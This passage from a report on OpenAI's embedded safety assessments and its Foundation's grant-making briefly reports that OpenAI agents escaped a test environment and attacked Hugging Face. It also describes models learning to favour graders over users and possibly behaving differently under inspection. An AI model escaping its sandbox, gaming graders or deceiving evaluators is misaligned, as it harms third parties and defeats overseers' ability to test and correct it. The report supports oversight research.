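The idea gained support after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's rival Anthropic promised to host independent evaluators. On 12 September Altman promised the same, with "employee-like access" (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Later that month OpenAI published its principles for outside assessors. One is that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings (Constantin, *OpenAI sets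 out what safety assessors should test*, 2026).

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Depending on the assessment, they can use source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). They can also talk to some of the researchers responsible.

Apollo has the broadest task of the four. Six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them aligned or under control, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). They will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened while OpenAI used the models internally, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it.

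METR, which evaluates the risks of advanced models, will search for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities in doing so. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion.

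Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. It also sees the report before publication and can ask for redactions of confidential information.

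Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can share them with the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report. Transluce can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions, and it will report which of its access requests OpenAI refused.

### What the critics told NPR

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees. None of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She considers interviews important because employees can tell the assessors what the assessors have missed.

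If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. That would probably make an engineer hesitate to raise a concern discreetly. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

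Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. He had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, so he has experience with such work. He may also resent OpenAI for firing him. But Transluce, which has agreed to take part, also describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

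OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. OpenAI also intends to give Transluce broader access for a fuller assessment in early 2027, though they haven't settled the details. As of early December, OpenAI had not provided the access Altman promised, but it had given outsiders more access to its work than any of its grants had.

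### Why access can matter more than money

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders could not have caught the Hugging Face incident by testing a finished model, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Outside evaluators have often received a model only shortly before its release. By then the company may have been using it internally for months, with different permissions and safeguards from those its customers get. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) makes a similar point and recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least quarterly. OpenAI's first pilots are much more limited.

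Some questions can't be answered by studying only a finished model. In earlier joint work, Apollo and OpenAI found that as reinforcement learning progressed, models could increasingly favour what their graders preferred over what users had asked for. Seeing such a trend requires running the same tests on several checkpoints from one training run. Testing only the released model, even with $1 million in API credits, would not show when the behaviour began or which part of the training caused it.

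Apollo is using AI Safety Fund money to build black-box monitors, which may flag suspicious behaviour. Inside OpenAI, Apollo can also compare such behaviour with the training data and earlier versions of the model, which gives it a better chance of finding the cause.

Money is still the main obstacle for much other research. The Berkeley lab needed computers to retrain open models for its defence against prompt injection, and access to OpenAI's offices would not have helped. Embedded assessors also need salaries. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing, equipment and workspace, but Transluce has to pay its staff from other sources. This protects its independence, but a smaller group without other funding could not afford to accept the same offer.

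## The OpenAI Foundation's pledges and the scale of the money

OpenAI's charity had $14.1 million in cash at the end of 2024. A year later, as the OpenAI Foundation, it held an interest in the company worth about $167 billion and had promised to give away $25 billion. Even a small share of that pledge would be far more than OpenAI had ever offered outside safety researchers.

The OpenAI Foundation's wealth came from the restructuring of October 2025, when its shares were worth about $130 billion. EconoTimes reports that by the end of December the shares were worth $140.2 billion and the Foundation's warrant for more shares was worth $26.8 billion.

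### Why the stake is not cash

The Foundation needs cash to make grants, so it has to sell some of its OpenAI shares, borrow against them, or get money from the company or other donors. The shares don't trade on a stock exchange, so a seller has to find a private buyer. The warrant is even less useful for grants today because it can't pay off for many years.

But the Foundation could fund a year of grants with a small sale. At the year-end price, 1% of its shares would raise $1.4 billion. It could probably sell them without losing control of the company, because its power to appoint directors comes from a separate class of stock, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers from two advocacy groups. Raising the whole $25 billion at once would be much harder, since it would have to sell about 18% of its shares.

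The Foundation granted about $41 million in 2025, nearly three times the cash it had at the start of that year, so it has already found some new money. The public figures don't show whether that money came from the company, a donor or a sale of shares.

### The two pledges

The $25 billion pledge dates from the restructuring and covers health and "technical solutions to AI resilience". OpenAI did not divide the money between the two. It also declined to give a timetable, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026).

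The second pledge is smaller but has a deadline of March 2027. On 24 March 2026 the board's chair, Bret Taylor, said the Foundation would start to use its new resources by granting at least $1 billion over the next year (Taylor 2026, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*). The Foundation also announced that it would recruit an executive director (Beaty 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*).

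At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would take 25 years to give away $25 billion. Fulfilling its $25 billion pledge would take longer, because the $1 billion also pays for community grants and work on jobs, which that pledge does not cover.

### What OpenAI means by resilience

Wojciech Zaremba, who runs the resilience programme, compares AI with fire and electricity. "There is no way to align fire," he told Heath (2026), in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*. Early electrical wiring caused fires and electrocutions, and some cities debated giving up electricity. It remained dangerous in itself, but people made it safe to use with insulation, circuit breakers, a national code and independent testers such as Underwriters Laboratories. Zaremba wants society to build similar layers of protection around AI.

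His programme begins with four areas:

- **Biosecurity.** The Foundation favours defences that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and indoor air cleaning, because nobody can predict which one an attacker might design.
- **Cybersecurity.** It expects to concentrate on important organisations that can't afford strong defences of their own.
- **AI model safety.** It wants independent institutions to evaluate models, public infrastructure to verify that companies deploy them safely, and further research on alignment.
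- **Young people.** It plans to fund independent research on how AI affects their learning, development and relationships.

The comparison with electricity works well for the first two areas. An air filter removes an engineered virus whether or not its designer used AI, and a repaired water system is better protected against any attacker. The comparison works less well for model safety because a capable model, unlike electricity, might behave differently during an inspection. A testing body modelled on Underwriters Laboratories could therefore approve a dangerous system. Zaremba himself lists deception among the risks.

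Model safety is the area closest to what the Superalignment grants paid for. Zaremba did not announce a budget for it.

### What the Foundation has granted

The table lists the main sums the Foundation has announced since the restructuring. Some are awards to named organisations, and others are programme budgets.

| Date | Programme | Sum | Stage when announced | Safety research? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
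| December 2025 | First People-First AI Fund | $40.5 million | Awarded to 208 nonprofits | No |
| Spring 2026 | First People-First AI Fund, remainder | $9.5 million | Awarded | No |
| April 2026 | AI for Alzheimer's | $100 million | Grants announced | No |
| May 2026 | Jobs and economic futures | $250 million | Pledged | No |
| June 2026 | AI resilience | Over $130 million | Still being finalised | Partly |
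| September 2026 | Public Data for Health | Over $125 million | Grants announced | No |
| October 2026 | Second People-First AI Fund | $50 million | Awarded to 163 nonprofits | No |

The two People-First funds, of $50 million each, support community organisations. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes grants to a legal aid service in Bakersfield, a jazz workshop in Nashville and a newsroom in Honolulu, among others. Recipients can use any company's AI products or none. The grants are not meant to produce research on AI safety.

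The health grants pay for research, but not into the risks of AI. One recipient of the September money, OpenADMET, will create open datasets for testing whether AI can predict how the body absorbs a drug, according to *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026).

The 2026 entries add up to at least $664.5 million. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese news brief from 4 December 2026, reports that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. The brief attributes these figures to the Foundation's latest tax return, but that return covers 2025, so they more likely came from the Foundation itself.

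If the figures are right, the Foundation approved the full $1 billion almost four months before its deadline but had yet to pay a large part of it. The approvals exceed the sums in the table by about $335 million. Some of that may be for smaller programmes, and some may be for unannounced safety grants.

### Who received the safety money

At the start of June, Zaremba wrote that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants and would publish them "soon". There appears to be no public list of the recipients. In late September the Foundation was still presenting his June essay as its latest news on resilience, although it had since published posts about farming, health data and voice technology.

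It is therefore unclear how much of the $130 million is for model safety. An equal split between the four areas would give each about $32.5 million, but the Foundation could have put most of the first grants into pandemic prevention.

The charity's only safety grants with named recipients and confirmed payments are still those of 2023 and 2024. The $7.5 million for the Alignment Project may not be the Foundation's money.

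The Foundation has also been less open about how it chooses resilience grants than about its community grants. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside advisers reviewed more than 3,000 applications for the first People-First fund and the board made the final decisions. Zaremba, who leads the resilience programme, names no reviewers in his essay and describes no way to apply.

The People-First fund is also the clearest case of a renewed grant programme. The Foundation committed the second $50 million before opening applications for it, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, and a few of the first grantees received money again. Nothing public shows that the Foundation has continued its support for Duke, the Center for AI Safety or any of the universities that received Superalignment grants, though some could be among the unnamed resilience grantees.

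### What the 2025 figures add to the Superalignment record

About half of the $10 million Superalignment pledge is missing from the 2024 return. The charity might have paid it in 2025, and its total for that year helps test that possibility.

The charity probably didn't pay the missing $5.07 million that year. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, and the first People-First awards came to $40.5 million for 208 organisations. That leaves about $500,000 for everything else, or at most about $1 million allowing for rounding, which would cover a third payment of $333,333 to the Center for AI Safety but not the $5.07 million.

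The charity probably paid nearly all of the People-First awards in 2025, because the number of organisations matches so closely. It could have paid some in 2026, which would leave more room in the 2025 total for other grants. If OpenAI paid the other half of the Superalignment pledge by the end of 2025, the money almost certainly came from the company or went directly from Schmidt to the grantees.

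### The grants beside the charity's resources

The charity's safety grants have grown since 2023, but its resources have grown much faster. The table measures those resources by the charity's cash in 2023 and 2024, when it had little else to spend, and by the value of its stake in OpenAI after that.

| Year | Safety grants | Stage | Resources used for comparison | Grants as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
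| 2023 | $0.67 million, including Duke | Paid | $20.7 million in cash at year-end | 3% |
| 2024 | $6.26 million | Paid | $20.7 million in cash at the start of the year | 30% |
| 2025 | Probably under $1 million | Paid | $167 billion in shares and rights at year-end | Under 0.001% |
| 2026 | Over $130 million, including other resilience work | Being finalised in June | The same $167 billion | 0.08% |

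The $130 million is about 21 times what the charity paid for safety research in 2024. By this measure, its resources are about 8,000 times larger than in 2024. The comparison exaggerates the change, because cash is much easier to spend than shares and the charity already controlled a valuable company in 2024. But the Foundation could now fund far more safety research than its predecessor, even if it sold only a tiny part of its stake.

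### The grants beside OpenAI's business

There appear to be no public accounts of OpenAI's spending for every year since 2023, so this report uses revenue as a rough guide to its size. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI's revenue in November 2026 was about $50 billion a year, or $137 million a day. The $130 million for resilience is slightly less than one day's revenue, and the $7.5 million for the Alignment Project is about 80 minutes' worth.

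A company can take in $50 billion in revenue and still lose money. These figures also leave out OpenAI's internal safety research, whose cost the company hasn't published. The comparison therefore can't measure OpenAI's overall commitment to safety, but it suggests that the company could increase its outside grants several times over with little effect on its finances.

OpenAI has made larger offers when they involve its own products. In September 2026 it pledged $1 billion in subsidised access to cyber-defence models, which is more than seven times the resilience figure, though it isn't cash.

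### The grants beside other funders

Setting the resilience programme aside, OpenAI's main commitments to outside safety research since 2023 add up as follows:

| Programme | Sum | Pledge or payment |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Grant Program, original fund | $1 million | Pledge |
| Superalignment Fast Grants | $10 million | Pledge, jointly with Schmidt |
| AI Safety Fund | $1 million | Payment |
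| AI and mental health grants | Up to $2 million | Pledge |
| The Alignment Project | $7.5 million | Pledge |
| Research on AI and children | $2 million | Pledge |
| **Total** | **Up to $23.5 million** | |

If Schmidt provided half of the Fast Grants, OpenAI's own share of the total is $18.5 million. The table leaves out programmes with no announced total, such as the Safety Fellowship. It also leaves out the later cybersecurity credits, which mainly pay for access to OpenAI's products, and the two payments to the Center for AI Safety, which were made without a public pledge.

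Coefficient Giving, a large American philanthropic funder, gave more than this in a single grant of $36 million to Redwood Research, according to Stan (2026) in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Redwood is one of the two groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The Alignment Project's £27 million from all its donors is also worth about $36 million.

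OpenAI has therefore been a modest funder of outside safety research for a company of its size. The resilience programme could change this quickly. If a quarter of the first $130 million went to model safety, that would exceed all the commitments in the table combined. But until the Foundation publishes the grants, outsiders cannot tell whether it has become one of the field's main funders or is mostly supporting other causes.

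### Whether the Foundation is too slow

Not For Private Gain argued in September 2026 that the Foundation had started slowly. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March, nearly five months after the restructuring, and still had no chief executive. The campaign found this surprising because Sam Altman had said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI (artificial general intelligence) by the end of the year. If he is right, a grant in 2026 could be much more useful than the same grant in 2030, because a two-year project that starts in 2030 might finish too late to matter.

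The Foundation's answer is that it is new. In its August recruitment post, *Come build the OpenAI Foundation*, it described itself as still under construction and repeated its goal of investing at least $1 billion within a year. This is a fair defence for the first few months, because the charity had only one employee in 2024 and careful grant-making takes people who can judge proposals. The approvals that TMTPost reported in December also weaken the charge that the Foundation as a whole is slow. The charge is harder to answer for safety research, since the recipients of the June grants were still unnamed.

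### Whether it is giving too little

American private foundations must pay out about 5% of their assets each year, and the pledge is usually compared with that requirement. The rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation, which is legally a public charity despite its name. If it did, 5% of the foundation's $167 billion stake would be $8.35 billion a year, more than eight times the March pledge. Not For Private Gain values the stake at close to $200 billion, which would raise the figure to about $10 billion.

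Alignment research couldn't absorb that much at once. The Alignment Project received about 800 applications, and its average award was £450,000. Giving that amount to every applicant, including the weak ones, would cost £360 million, or about $480 million. So the 5% rule is a poor guide to how much the Foundation should spend on alignment, though it could spend the rest on other parts of its mission.

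The Alignment Project turned down more than 700 applicants. Funding the best 80 of them would cost about $48 million, which the OpenAI Foundation could raise by selling 0.03% of its shares at the year-end price. Lack of money therefore can't explain leaving such projects unfunded. There might be too few good ones, but the Foundation would have to show that.

A better defence is that the Foundation exists to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and its directors can reasonably believe that a treatment for Alzheimer's disease or better protection against pandemics serves that purpose. Even Not For Private Gain considers the chosen areas consistent with the mission and calls the early hires promising. But many other donors and governments pay for medical research, and few pay for independent checks on advanced AI, so a dollar may make more difference in safety research if there are good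 projects to fund.

The Foundation's grants also do less good if they replace money the company would have spent anyway. Not For Private Gain raises this concern about RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. The Foundation became a founding partner, while Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute through their businesses. The same problem could arise with safety grants. If OpenAI needs an outside group to test a model before release, the company should pay for the test. The Foundation could then support work that no company has a reason to fund, such as research into whether the tests can be trusted.

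### Whether it is independent enough

Critics also object that the Foundation shares nearly all its directors with the company, which matters more for safety research than for its other grants. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the two organisations were "tied together, not just at the hips but at the ankles". When nonprofit health insurers in California became businesses in the 1990s, the charitable assets went to separately governed foundations.

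OpenAI chose to keep the ties. Taylor argues that as the company becomes more valuable, its charity will have more to give. This is true, but the arrangement also gives the Foundation a financial interest in good news about OpenAI. If a grantee discovered a flaw that lowered the company's value by 10%, the Foundation's shares would lose $14 billion, or 14 times what it promised to grant in its first year.

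Stan sees a similar problem across the field, because much of the future funding for safety depends on the wealth of AI companies. Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic list their shares. The Foundation could reduce its conflict of interest by selling some of its shares and investing the money elsewhere. This would also protect future grants from a fall in the value of AI companies, which is why Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations, wants the Foundation to diversify.

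There is some evidence that the Foundation can support its critics. PICO California, a member of that coalition, received $450,000 from the first People-First fund and planned to keep campaigning. Its director said the grant came with no limits on advocacy beyond the standard rules for charities. But a community group that criticises OpenAI's structure is a smaller threat to the business than a researcher who finds a dangerous fault in its newest model.

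The restructuring agreements offer a partial remedy. They gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director who, like Zico Kolter, serves only on the Foundation's board. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July, sit on both boards and run companies that are OpenAI customers. On 9 September the Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, was joining its board. He is well qualified to judge safety grants. He would also meet the requirement if he stays off the company's board, though two such directors would still be a small minority.
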